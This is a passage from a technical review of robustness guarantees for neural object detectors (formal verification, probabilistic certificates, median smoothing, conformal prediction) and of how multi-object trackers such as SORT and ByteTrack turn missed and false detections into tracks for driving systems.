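Elboher and colleagues emphasise that their method settles about 70% more queries. All of that gain comes from counterexamples, and VerifIoU produced more proofs on both datasets. The comparison also left out CROWN's edge intervals, which had given VerifIoU its best results, because that setting did not support the chosen perturbation sizes. For the runway dataset, the text reports 434 settled queries, but the table entries add up to 394.

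If both methods are sound, a quick pass with VerifIoU followed by a search for counterexamples would settle at least 480 of the 680 digit queries. The runway results are harder to interpret because that detector's mean IoU was 0.52, barely above the required 0.5. Many of its failures may come from poor accuracy overall rather than unusual sensitivity to small changes.

### From one output box to anchor boxes

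Detectors such as SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 output offsets rather than box coordinates. The offsets shift and stretch anchor boxes, which are template boxes of fixed sizes spread over the image. In YOLOv2, for example, an anchor of width p and an offset o give a box of width p · eᵒ · s, where s is the grid spacing. The centre is computed from a separate offset using another nonlinear function.

IoUCert, by Brückner and colleagues, uses the fact that a box's centre coordinates, width and height each increase with their own offset. A range for an offset therefore gives an exact range for the corresponding quantity. A verifier loses precision only when it converts these ranges into separate intervals for the box's edges.

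Suppose a real object runs from 0 to 100 horizontally, and the predicted box matches it exactly at the top and bottom. The centre of the predicted box lies between 40 and 60 and its width between 80 and 120. Its left edge can then be anywhere from −20 to 20 and its right edge anywhere from 80 to 120. Taken separately, these intervals allow a box from 20 to 80, with an IoU of 0.6, even though that box is 60 wide and the network cannot produce a width below 80.

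IoUCert changes coordinates so that it optimises over the edges while keeping the original limits:

80 ≤ left + right ≤ 120 (twice the centre)

80 ≤ right − left ≤ 120 (the width)

The lowest IoU that satisfies both lines is 0.8. If the required IoU were 0.7, IoUCert's constraints would give a proof and the separate edge intervals would not.

On a graph with the left edge on one axis and the right edge on the other, the limits enclose a tilted rectangle. IoUCert needs to consider only 13 points on this graph:

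- the 4 corners of the rectangle
- the 8 points where the lines through its four sides cross the two lines on which the predicted left or right edge matches the real one
- the 1 point where both edges match

Elsewhere inside the rectangle, moving an edge towards the real one raises the IoU, so the point cannot be an extreme. Along a side, the IoU between two neighbouring crossing points either stays constant or moves in one direction, so only the two ends need checking. The top and bottom edges have 13 points of their own, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 combinations for any box and any detector. IoUCert discards those that break a limit or do not form a valid box, calculates the IoU of the rest, and keeps the lowest and highest values.

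On SSD, the resulting IoU ranges were 51% to 65% narrower than those from Cohen and colleagues' method, but total running time only went from about 5% faster to 5% slower. Branch and bound keeps splitting the difficult cases until even the looser bounds are good enough, and the looser bounds take less computation. The new bounds were not the main reason IoUCert could verify these detectors in a reasonable time.

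### Which boxes could have the highest score?

Because the order of the scores can change, IoUCert computes the lowest possible score of each box and uses the highest of these as a threshold. It then discards every box whose score cannot reach the threshold.

In the earlier example, box A is well placed, with an IoU of 0.85, and box B is badly placed, with an IoU of 0.45. If, under the allowed changes, A scores between 0.58 and 0.64, B between 0.57 and 0.62, and a third box, C, between 0.30 and 0.45, then A has the highest minimum score, 0.58. B can also reach 0.58, but C cannot, so IoUCert has to check both A and B.

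IoUCert returns "robust" if every remaining box has the right class, a high enough score and enough overlap with the real object. It returns "non-robust" if, for example, none of the remaining boxes can overlap the object enough. Here A passes and B fails at a required IoU of 0.5, so IoUCert returns "unknown" and splits the problem further. If it finds a set of allowed images on which B always scores higher than A, it has found a failure. It can therefore detect the change of order that checking box A alone would miss.

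### What IoUCert proved

Brückner and colleagues tested an SSD model with 11.3 million parameters and YOLOv3-tiny models with 8.7 million, all trained on LARD runway images. Their YOLOv2 model was a simplified version trained on everyday photographs. For each model, they chose 50 images at random from those on which it was correct. The table shows the results for changes in brightness.

| Model | Image size | Proved at 0.1 | Mean time | Proved at 0.3 | Mean time |
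|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 128 × 128 | 40 of 50 | 731 s | 9 of 50 | 458 s |
| YOLOv2, simplified | 52 × 52 | 47 of 50 | 24 s | 28 of 50 | 39 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 64 × 64 | 50 of 50 | 20 s | 50 of 50 | 56 s |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 | 50 of 50 | 191 s | 42 of 50 | 381 s |

The remaining images in the table were all non-robust, so the verifier reached a definite answer for every image. YOLOv3 was more robust to motion blur. At a strength of 0.5, IoUCert proved robustness for at least 49 of 50 images at every blur angle and both image sizes.

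A brightness change of 0.3 is not comparable in size with the white noise in Cohen and colleagues' tests, even though the number is hundreds of times larger. A single number determines a brightness change, whereas white noise changes all 49,152 values in a 128 by 128 colour image independently. Brückner and colleagues report results only for brightness, contrast and motion blur, so their high success rates are little evidence of protection against an attacker who can alter individual pixels.

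The models are also much smaller than those in a car. The YOLOv3-tiny models use three anchors in every cell of two grids, which gives 60 candidate boxes at the lower resolution and 240 at the higher one. A full-sized YOLO design has 25,200. Higher resolution raised average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 87% to 99%, but it also made the model slower to verify and less robust to large changes in brightness.

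YOLOv3 normally shrinks its internal images by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area. Brückner and colleagues replaced this with average pooling, which is linear and needs no approximation. At a brightness change of 0.3, they proved all 50 images for the low-resolution model with average pooling, in a mean time of 56 seconds. With max pooling, they proved only 15 of the 50 and ran out of time on 33, with a mean of 1,602 seconds.

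Replacing max pooling with average pooling lowered accuracy only slightly, from 86.9% to 86.6%, so a manufacturer could reasonably adopt the change. But the proofs apply only to the modified network and give no guarantee for an existing YOLOv3 model with max pooling. More recent YOLO models also have attention layers or no anchor boxes, both of which Brückner and colleagues consider highly challenging for current verifiers.

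Fifty images are enough to compare methods but not to certify a detector. If 6% of all suitable images were non-robust, a random sample of 50 would still contain none of them about 4.5% of the time. The sample also excludes every image on which the detector was already wrong.

### Is the highest-scoring box enough?

IoUCert replaces all post-processing with selecting the highest-scoring box above the threshold. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality for a single object. They reason that every post-processing method keeps the highest-scoring box and a correct output contains exactly one box, so that box must be the highest-scoring one. Therefore, whenever the full detector is correct, the simplified detector is correct too.

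However, an engineer who has verified the simplified detector needs the opposite implication, that the full detector is correct whenever the simplified one is. With a suppression threshold of 0.7, boxes A and B both survive NMS. If A always scores higher than B, IoUCert returns "robust", although the full detector outputs two boxes for one object and is wrong by IoUCert's own definition. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that post-processing may leave several boxes, but treat this as a case where the simplified detector does better.

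The proof still implies a weaker property after NMS. Greedy NMS never deletes the box with the highest score, so if that box always fits the object and has the right class, the object cannot disappear, provided NMS ranks the boxes by the same score as the proof. IoUCert can therefore rule out a missed object, but not an extra box. If a landing system uses only the highest-scoring box, as the SSD model in these tests does, the proof covers the selection step completely.

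The argument no longer works when an image contains two objects of the same class. Suppose every box on a far pedestrian scores at most 0.7, while one box on a near pedestrian always scores at least 0.8. IoUCert's selection rule would discard all the boxes on the far pedestrian before checking their positions. IoUCert could then return "robust" even if the detector no longer detected that pedestrian. The same problem can arise with runways, because many large airports have parallel ones, although each LARD image shows only one runway.

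The argument could be repaired for objects that are far apart. If no box near one pedestrian can overlap a box near another enough to suppress it, the highest-scoring box near each pedestrian survives, and a verifier could check each pedestrian's boxes separately. The verifier would first have to prove that this limit on overlap holds for every allowed image.

The repair fails when one pedestrian stands partly behind another. Whether a box on the second pedestrian survives then depends on its overlap with the boxes on the first and on the order of all their scores. Ten competing boxes can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. A verifier would not have to examine each order, but it would need bounds on the relations between boxes as well as on each box. Like Brückner and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues leave NMS for later work. Elboher and colleagues restrict their work to single objects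 because they do not formalise post-processing.

### The detector benchmarks in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives developers a common set of problems. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Only 117 came from its three detector benchmarks.

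The largest of these, with 72 problems, uses the simplified YOLOv2 network that Brückner and colleagues also tested. The network outputs five boxes for each of 169 grid cells, or 845 in total. The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. It applies to the raw output, before NMS, so a detector would pass even if a worse box outscored the good one and NMS then deleted the good one.

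Ladner and colleagues do not describe the other two benchmarks, CCTSDB-YOLO with 39 problems and Collins Aerospace with six. Their summary of the network layers lists no suppression step for either. Brückner and colleagues observe that the competition's detector problems concern particular anchor boxes and class predictions rather than the whole detector.

Both benchmarks have been in the competition since at least 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that verifiers proved 11 of the CCTSDB-YOLO properties and found counterexamples to 28. They found counterexamples to all six Collins Aerospace properties, so that benchmark tested their ability to find failures but not to prove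 that none exist.

The competition also provides evidence on whether verifiers are sound in practice. In the 2026 regular track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer and settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. A proof about a detector therefore depends on the verifier's code being correct, as well as the mathematics.

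A new version of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, may make it easier to include post-processing. Ladner and colleagues report that it supports nonlinear operations, which are needed to compute the areas in the IoU formula. Benchmark designers should be able to state conditions on the overlap between two predicted boxes directly, without adding layers to the network.

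## What can be guaranteed about the complete single-frame detector?

Sound verifiers stop before NMS and work only on small networks. Researchers have accepted weaker guarantees to cover a full-sized detector and its NMS step. The guarantee from one method applies to random noise instead of every possible change to the image. Median smoothing replaces the detector with a more stable version, and conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds on average over many images.

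### Sampling the network, then solving for NMS

Liu and colleagues treat the network as a black box and NMS as a set of exact rules. Their three-step method certifies one object in one image at a time.

The first step estimates how far noise can move the network's outputs. Liu and colleagues run the network on 30,000 noisy copies of the image and record the largest change in each output. They then draw 5,000 new copies and find the smallest factor that, applied to all the recorded ranges, makes them contain the new outputs too. Suppose the score of box A moved by at most 0.030 in the first batch and its centre by at most 4 pixels. If the worst output in the second batch exceeds its range by 10%, every range grows by 10%, to 0.033 for the score and 4.4 pixels for the centre.

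The number of samples required grows with the number of unknowns, so using a single factor keeps it manageable. With one unknown, the formula requires about 2,000 samples in the second batch. A separate IoU bound for each of 25,200 candidate boxes would require more than 11 million samples, and a separate bound for every output would require about a billion. The size of the first batch does not affect the guarantee, but a larger batch gives tighter ranges.

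In the second step, the optimiser Gurobi searches these ranges for a combination of outputs that would make the object disappear after NMS. Each candidate box that keeps the right class and a high enough score guarantees the smaller of two IoUs with the object, its own lowest possible IoU and the lowest possible IoU of any box that could delete it. If box A's IoU cannot fall below 0.80, but box B could delete A and have an IoU of only 0.42, then A guarantees 0.42. The highest IoU guaranteed by any candidate is the bound for the object. This step takes 4.9 seconds per object on average and adds no statistical uncertainty.

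The search is stricter than it needs to be. It requires the same box to detect the object in every combination, although different boxes could do so in different noisy images. It also treats the outputs as independent, so it includes combinations that no noisy image produces.

The third step deals with those impossible combinations. When the optimiser finds a failure, Liu and colleagues draw 2,000 more noisy copies and estimate how close the network's real outputs come to it. If the estimated distance is at most 0.01, the method returns "unsafe". Otherwise it removes a ball around the false counterexample from the search and repeats the second step. They deliberately estimate low, because the nearest of 2,000 samples is a poor guide to the true distance in a space with about two million dimensions.

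Removing one ball raised the IoU bounds by 0.08 to 0.17 on average. But each ball may contain a few real outputs, so every round weakens the guarantee, and Liu and colleagues stop after one. At the same settings, ten rounds would lower both the guaranteed share and the confidence from 98% to about 89%. Because of the limit on rounds, "unsafe" often means only that the method could not certify the object.

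If the method returns "safe", it guarantees with at least 98% confidence that the object remains detected after NMS in at least 98% of noisy versions of the image. The confidence is below 100% because the 37,000 samples may be unrepresentative. The guarantee is weaker if all five pedestrians in an image must remain detected at once, because each may disappear in a different 2% of the noisy images. Simply combining the five certificates guarantees only that all five remain detected in at least 90% of the noisy images, with 90% confidence.

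### Results on everyday photographs

Liu and colleagues tested eight full-sized YOLO models on 100 COCO images with 527 objects. They added uniform noise of up to one or two brightness steps (1/255 or 2/255) to every pixel value. To check the certificates, they drew another million noisy copies for each object. For three of the models, the table converts their published rates at a required IoU of 0.5 into numbers of objects.

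| Model | Noise | Robust in the million-copy test | Certified | Certified but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, extra large | 1/255 | 390 | 374 | 4 |
| YOLO11, extra large | 2/255 | 379 | 325 | 2 |
| YOLO11, medium | 1/255 | 363 | 350 | 5 |
| YOLO11, medium | 2/255 | 346 | 324 | 2 |
| YOLOv8, extra large | 1/255 | 385 | 366 | 0 |
| YOLOv8, extra large | 2/255 | 370 | 333 | 1 |

The method certified most of the objects that were robust in the test, but a smaller share when the noise doubled. The few wrong certificates are consistent with the guarantee, which allows failures in up to 2% of noisy images and a 2% chance that a certificate is wrong.

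More than a quarter of the objects were not robust even at the lower noise level. Doubling the noise added only 11 to 17 objects, so the detectors probably missed most of the first group in the original photographs too. Verification around an image cannot help with an object that the detector already misses in that image.

Liu and colleagues ran two smaller tests and found no wrong certificates in either. The first checked for false appearances on ten images with uniform, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise. The method certified 92.3% of the robust cases for two of the noise types, a figure that 12 out of 13 would give. The second test used 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, but the noise was at most two thirds of a brightness step.

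### Random noise is much milder than an attack

Random noise is a reasonable model of the noise in a camera sensor, and Liu and colleagues say they are concerned with sensor noise rather than attackers. The difference between sensor noise and an attack is large because random changes mostly cancel out.

Suppose a box's score were a sum of all 1,228,800 values in a 640 by 640 colour image, each with the same weight w. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by 1,228,800 × w × ε. With uniform noise between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of the change is 640 × w × ε. The attack therefore changes the score 1,920 times as much as typical noise of the same maximum size. Real networks are not linear, but a gradient attack uses the same effect by calculating the harmful direction for each value.

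Liu and colleagues compared their IoU bounds with the results of such an attack, projected gradient descent, which changed each image in 20 steps. The mean absolute difference ranged from 0.39 to 0.53 across the eight models, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of that size could mean that a box has a certified IoU of 0.8 but an attacker can reduce it to 0.3.

The results table gives the size of the difference but not its direction. The attack's IoU is very probably lower than the bound on average. A simpler statistical method, which took its bounds from a million random images, differed from the attack even more, by 0.47 to 0.62. Its bounds should be too high, because random images seldom come close to the worst case. Liu and colleagues' more cautious ranges should give lower bounds, and their bounds were indeed closer to the attack's IoU. For individual objects the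 order may be reversed, for example when the ranges are so wide that the bound falls to zero.

The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests, because a separate experiment in the same paper, which varied the confidence and suppression thresholds, found differences of only 0.07 to 0.16. Liu and colleagues also call a bound tighter when it is closer to the attack's result. This can mislead, because a bound for random noise may correctly lie far above that result if the attack images are too rare to affect it. For an engineer worried about attackers, the attack's result is the relevant figure.

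### Is the method unsound?

Brückner and colleagues write that the probabilistic verifier of Liu and colleagues "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". For full-sized YOLO models, this criticism is correct but weak, because a PAC guarantee explicitly permits some failures. Liu and colleagues state that their method gives no deterministic guarantee.

The words "even for small models" are harder to justify. For small networks, Liu and colleagues describe a version of the third step that uses a mathematical lower bound on the distance instead of samples. They apply it to the runway network of Cohen and colleagues and call the result sound. Brückner and colleagues give no counterexample or test to support their criticism.

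A more specific reason for caution is that the pseudocode for the NMS step doesn't match Liu and colleagues' definition. The definition compares a good box with every badly placed box of the same class that could delete it. The pseudocode divides the boxes into those that always have the right class and those that only might have it, then compares boxes from the first group only with boxes from the second. In the earlier example, A and B both always have the right class, so someone who followed the pseudocode literally would never compare them and could certify the object even though B sometimes deletes A.

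This may be an error in the write-up rather than the program. The tests produced very few wrong certificates, so if the program contains the error, it seldom matters for random noise on ordinary photographs. But anyone relying on the method should check that the program follows the definition.

### Median smoothing

The first certified defence for detectors, published in 2020, covers attacks. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang and colleagues make 2,000 copies of an image, each with strong random noise added, clean up each copy with a denoising network, and run the complete detector, including NMS, on each one. The output is the median of each box coordinate over the 2,000 runs.

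An attacker can move this median only to a limited extent. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ε the largest total change that the attacker may make to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Then the median on any attacked image lies between two percentiles of the results on the original image:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

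Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If those percentiles for a box's left edge are pixels 118 and 126, no allowed attack can move the median left edge outside that interval. The method then checks the worst box that these intervals permit. The percentile bounds come from samples, so they too hold only with a stated confidence, here 99.999% each.

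The median suits this purpose better than the mean because a few extreme results hardly affect it. If the detector finds one box in most runs and a very different one in the rest, the mean lies between the two.

Matching boxes across the 2,000 runs is difficult because a noisy copy can add a box or change the order of the list. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and by position in a three-by-three grid, then sort each group by location. A dog detected in only some runs therefore does not affect the matching of car boxes. Without the grouping, certified average precision fell from 4.2% to 1.2%.

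Even 4.2% was very low. The original YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.7% on COCO, and smoothing reduced it to about 32% before any attack. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector had a precision of 91.9% and a recall of 20.9%. Its certified recall was 11.4%, so the method could guarantee a correct box for about one object in nine. Its certified precision, which is the number of guaranteed correct boxes divided by the largest number of boxes an attack could produce, was 29.7%.

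These attacks are also weak by the usual standards. A total change of 0.36, spread evenly over a 640 by 640 colour image, is about a twelfth of a brightness step per value. Robustness may be better than the certificates suggest, since one attack lowered recall by only 1.1%. However, that attack estimated its direction from only five noisy samples at each of its 20 steps, so a more thorough attack might have lowered recall further.

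The noise has to be strong compared with the attack. Liu and colleagues calculate that with a noise standard deviation of 1/765, certifying a total change of 2/255 would take about 3.9 billion samples. The ratio ε/σ is then 6, so the method would have to estimate percentiles that only about one run in a billion exceeds. Stronger noise avoids this problem but makes the objects harder to detect, which is why smoothing reduces accuracy so much.

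The certificate applies only to the smoothed detector, which takes the median over 2,000 noisy copies of each image. The original detector may still miss a pedestrian in an attacked image when the smoothed one does not. A car relying on the certificate would therefore have to run the network 2,000 times per frame, or 20,000 times a second at ten frames per second. Liu and colleagues' method needs more samples, but only once, during verification, and the car can use the original detector.

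### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures a detector's errors on labelled images held out from training, and uses those errors to set a safety margin for new images. It needs no access to the network's internals and no model of the noise.

Suppose an engineer has 19 pedestrians that the detector found in held-out images. For each, the engineer measures the margin by which the predicted box would have to extend on its worst side to contain the true box. The two largest margins are 7 and 15 pixels, and the engineer adds 7 pixels to every side of all future boxes. If the next pedestrian comes from the same conditions, its margin is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It is among the 18 smallest with a probability of at least 18/20, so the widened box contains the pedestrian with a probability of at least 90%.

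In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), only 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their predicted boxes before such a margin was added. A box fails this test if it is even one pixel too small on one side, so the low figure does not mean that the detector was bad. With a target of 90%, a fixed margin raised coverage to 92.1%, and a margin proportional to the size of the box raised it to 89.4%. A result slightly below the target is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over many repetitions, each with new calibration and test data.

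An application may not need a box that covers every pixel of an object. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also considers a weaker target, covering a stated share of the object's pixels. For a self-driving car, the missing pixels could be a pedestrian's arm stretched out toward the road, so the choice between full and partial coverage depends on how the planner uses the box.

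An average over all objects can also hide a poor result for one class. If 90% of objects are cars with 95% coverage and 10% are pedestrians with 45% coverage, overall coverage is still 90%. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) therefore calibrates each class separately. But the detector may assign the wrong class and so select the wrong margin. The method's first step therefore produces a set of possible classes that contains the true one with a probability of at least 99%, and the second step uses this set to choose the margins. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that smaller class sets give tighter boxes, since the method has to allow for the class in the set that needs the largest margin.

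A box has four edges, and 90% coverage for each edge alone would guarantee only 60% for the whole box. The simple remedy is to allow each edge a quarter of the total error, but this makes the margins larger than necessary when errors tend to occur together. Timans and colleagues use the correlation between the edges to reduce the margins. They also let the margin vary with the object, because a 7-pixel margin matters little for a pedestrian who fills half the image but could double the width of one far away.

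Their guarantee covers only objects that the detector finds. If it finds 70% of pedestrians and the widened boxes contain 90% of those, only 63% of all pedestrians are inside their boxes. The railway figures also cover only detected objects.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, address part of this problem by calibrating the confidence threshold as well. They treat NMS as part of the detector and first choose a threshold that keeps enough of the remaining boxes. Then they set the margin and the class sets. They build on a method that replaces the yes-or-no question of coverage with a loss, such as the share of objects missed in an image. It chooses the smallest correction λ for which

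(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration image i, n is the number of calibration images, B is the largest possible loss and α is the permitted average loss. Adding B treats the new image as if it had the largest possible loss. In the example with 19 pedestrians, B is 1 and α is 0.1, so the formula allows one failure, which again gives 7 pixels.

Very small risks need a lot of data because, under the formula, α cannot be smaller than B / (n + 1), even if the loss is zero on every calibration image. With B equal to 1, guaranteeing an average loss of one in a million would take at least 999,999 labelled images.

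The theory also requires the loss to reach zero at the most permissive setting. A lower confidence threshold cannot restore a box that NMS has deleted or create one that the network never produced. Then only a very wide margin around some other box could cover the pedestrian. The guarantee would remain valid, but the box would be almost useless to the planner for locating the pedestrian.

All these methods assume that new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images. If the engineer collected the 19 pedestrians in daylight, the guarantee does not hold at dusk. Even under the same conditions, the 90% is an average. According to Timans and colleagues, no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual image without assumptions about the data.

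### Enlarging a box when only its IoU is known

Margins can also come from geometry instead of data, as in the box enlargement of Schuster and colleagues (2022). Suppose the IoU between the predicted and the true box is at least τ, and the predicted box has width w. If the true box extends a distance d beyond it on one side, the shared part is at most w wide while the true box is wider than the shared part by at least d. The IoU is therefore at most w / (w + d), which gives

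d ≤ w × (1/τ − 1)

The limit is exact, because a true box that matches the predicted one on three sides and extends by d on the fourth reaches it. As the error could be on any side, the enlarged box must be 2/τ − 1 times as wide and as tall as the original. For a predicted pedestrian box of 40 by 100 pixels, this gives:

| Guaranteed IoU | Enlargement factor | Enlarged box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 120 × 300 pixels |
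| 0.7 | 1.86 | 74 × 186 pixels |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 49 × 122 pixels |

An IoU of 0.5 is thus a weak basis for deciding where a car may drive. The 7-pixel margin from the conformal example would give a box of 54 by 114 pixels, much smaller than the first two, but it covers only 90% of cases. If the IoU bound holds, a box enlarged by the geometric margin always contains the whole object, so a proof about IoU can also establish where the object is. The margin doesn't help when the detector produces no box for an object.

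### Which guarantee answers which question?

The guarantees differ in three ways: what they promise, for which inputs, and for which version of the detector.

| Method | Promise | Inputs | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoUCert | The highest-scoring box is always correct | Every allowed change in brightness, contrast or blur to one image | A small network, before NMS |
| Liu and colleagues | A correct box survives in at least 98% of cases, with 98% confidence | Random noise around one image | The original full-sized detector with NMS |
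| Median smoothing | Each coordinate stays within a calculated interval, with high confidence | Every change to one image up to a total size | The median of 2,000 noisy runs, each with NMS |
| Conformal prediction | The widened box contains the object in a stated share of cases | New images from the calibration conditions | The original detector with NMS and a margin |
| Geometric enlargement | The enlarged box contains the object | Any image for which the IoU bound holds | Any detector, with enlarged boxes |

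The percentages in the table measure different things and can't be compared. Liu and colleagues' 98% is a share of the noisy versions of one photograph, whereas a conformal 90% is a share of different objects. A detector could have a 98% certificate for every pedestrian it finds and still miss a quarter of all pedestrians. A detector with 90% conformal coverage could miss every pedestrian in attacked images, because the calibration images contain no attacks.

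For ordinary driving, conformal prediction comes closest to answering how often the detector will be right, provided that the calibration images represent the road and the guarantee includes missed objects. Liu and colleagues' method is more useful for finding which correct detections are fragile. To combine the two kinds of evidence, an engineer could apply this method to a random sample of new images and estimate the share of objects it certifies. Neither method covers deliberate attacks. For those, the options are proofs about small networks without NMS or a smoothed detector that is too slow and inaccurate for a car.

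## How does tracking change the effect of missed and false detections?

A tracker can bridge a short gap in detections, but it can also turn a short burst of false detections into an obstacle that lasts for seconds. How often each happens depends on the tracker's settings and on how the detector's errors are spread over time.

### From detections to tracks

In tracking by detection, the detector processes every frame separately and the tracker links the results. Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, introduced SORT, a simple tracker of this kind. SORT stores the centre, area and shape of each object's box, along with the speeds at which the centre and area change. For every new frame, it goes through five steps:

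1. Move each existing track's box to where it should be now, assuming constant velocity.
2. Calculate the IoU between every predicted box and every detected box, and pair them so that the total overlap is as large as possible. Reject pairs that overlap too little.
3. Correct each matched track with its detection.
4. Start a provisional track for each detection without a match, and confirm it only if further detections follow.
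5. Delete tracks that have gone too long without a match.

The pairing step handles all objects together. Suppose track 1 has an IoU of 0.6 with detection A and 0.5 with detection B, while track 2 has an IoU of 0.5 with A and doesn't overlap B. Taking the best pair first would join track 1 to A and leave track 2 without a detection. SORT uses the Hungarian algorithm, which joins track 1 to B and track 2 to A, for a total IoU of 1.0. One missing or misplaced box can therefore change the match of a neighbouring object whose own detection was correct.

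### Weighing a prediction against a detection

SORT makes its corrections with a Kalman filter, which takes a weighted average of the predicted and detected positions. The weights depend on how uncertain each one is. In one dimension, with a known velocity, let x be the last estimated position in pixels, v the velocity in pixels per frame and p the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard deviation). Let q be the variance that one frame of unpredictable motion adds, z the detected position and s the variance of the detector's error. Then:

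predicted position: x′ = x + v

predicted variance: p′ = p + q

gain: k = p′ / (p′ + s)

new position: x′ + k · (z − x′)

new variance: (1 − k) · p′

Suppose the centre of a pedestrian's box was at pixel 300 in the last frame and moves 4 pixels per frame, with p = 5, q = 4 and s = 16. The prediction is pixel 304 with a variance of 9, or a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The detector puts the centre at pixel 310, with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The gain is 9 / 25 = 0.36, so the new estimate is 304 + 0.36 × 6 = 306.2. Its variance is 0.64 × 9 = 5.8, or a standard deviation of 2.4 pixels, which is smaller than the prediction's or the detection's.

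If the detector misses the pedestrian in this frame, the tracker keeps the prediction of 304 and the variance of 9. The variance grows by 4 with every further miss. SORT's full filter also estimates velocity, and a detection ahead of the prediction raises that estimate. A misplaced box can therefore send a track in the wrong direction for many frames, which an attacker can exploit.

Error in a tracker's velocity estimate limits how long a gap it can usefully bridge. Suppose the pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and the estimated velocity is wrong by 1 pixel per frame. After 27 missed frames, the predicted box is 27 pixels off and its IoU with the correct box is 13 / 67, or 0.19. If the tracker requires an IoU of 0.2 for a match, it will treat the returning pedestrian as a new object. Until it confirms the new track, its only confirmed track for the pedestrian is the old one, which is in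 the wrong place.

Bewley and colleagues call the constant-velocity model a poor predictor of real motion and therefore delete a track after a single missed frame. An object that reappears gets a new identity. This suited their aim of linking neighbouring frames quickly, but a driving system with the same setting would lose track of a pedestrian whenever the detector missed them for a single frame.

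### Using the low-scoring boxes

Detection scores often fall when something partly hides an object. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows a pedestrian whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1 as another person passes in front. A tracker that accepts only boxes above 0.5 loses this pedestrian, although the detector still produces a box in the right place.

ByteTrack matches boxes to tracks in two rounds. It first tries to match the high-scoring boxes, by default those above 0.6, to all tracks. It then tries to match the low-scoring boxes to the remaining tracks, using only overlap. A low-scoring box that matches a track continues it, and the tracker discards the rest as background. Only an unmatched high-scoring box can start a new track.

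On MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, this reduced identity switches from SORT's 291 to 159. Multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), a score based on misses, false detections and identity switches, rose from 74.6 to 76.6. The second round recovered more real objects than false ones. *A Hybrid Approach To Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) describes a similar second round, and *ByteTrackV2* (2023) extends the method to three dimensions.

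The results on BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, were less clear. Zhang and colleagues left out the Kalman filter because it failed when the camera moved a lot and the labelled frames were far apart. Their method still had a higher MOTA, averaged over the classes, than SORT (39.4 against 30.9), but it also had more identity switches (27,902 against 10,067). The switches fell to 9,140 when they also compared the objects' appearance. An identity switch matters to a planner because the object's past motion may then be attached to the wrong track.

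With two-round matching, the minimum score a verifier should prove depends on the tracker's state, which a property of a single image doesn't include. For example, a guarantee that a pedestrian's box always scores at least 0.3 would be enough to continue an existing ByteTrack track, provided the box overlaps the track's predicted box, but not to start a new one.

ByteTrack also keeps lost tracks for 30 frames, but only to recognise returning objects. Unlike Autoware's tracker, it doesn't output their positions in the meantime. Two trackers with the same deletion time can therefore differ in whether the planner still receives the pedestrian's position during a gap in detections.

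### Six detections to start, sixty misses to stop

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the start and end of a track with two numbers, the hit count H and the reserved age R. The tracker confirms an object once the detector has found it in H frames, and deletes the track after R frames without a match. They cite earlier work that suggests setting H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

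| Event | Frames | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six detections in a row confirm a track | 6 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| Five detections, one miss, then six detections confirm it | 12 | 0.4 s | 5.6 m |
| The tracker deletes a track after its last detection | 60 | 2 s | 27.8 m |

The second row assumes that the tracker restarts its count after a miss, so a one-frame miss delays the track by 0.2 seconds. Once the track exists, the same miss has almost no effect because the tracker fills the gap with a prediction.

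False detections have the opposite pattern. A false box that appears for up to five frames never becomes a track. If it appears for six, the tracker confirms it and keeps it for two seconds after the last false detection, so a 0.2-second burst produces a false obstacle that lasts ten times as long. The tracker also keeps a real pedestrian for two seconds after they disappear behind a wall, which is useful if they soon reappear but may cause needless braking if they don't.

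*Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (2019) chose the suggested values because they gave the best MOTA on the training videos of a pedestrian benchmark. MOTA gives a missed pedestrian five metres ahead the same weight as one far away. It also counts ten scattered misses the same as ten in a row, provided the track's identity stays the same. The values are a reasonable starting point for experiments, but tuning them for MOTA does not show that they are safe for driving. Jia and colleagues note that real systems usually use smaller values.

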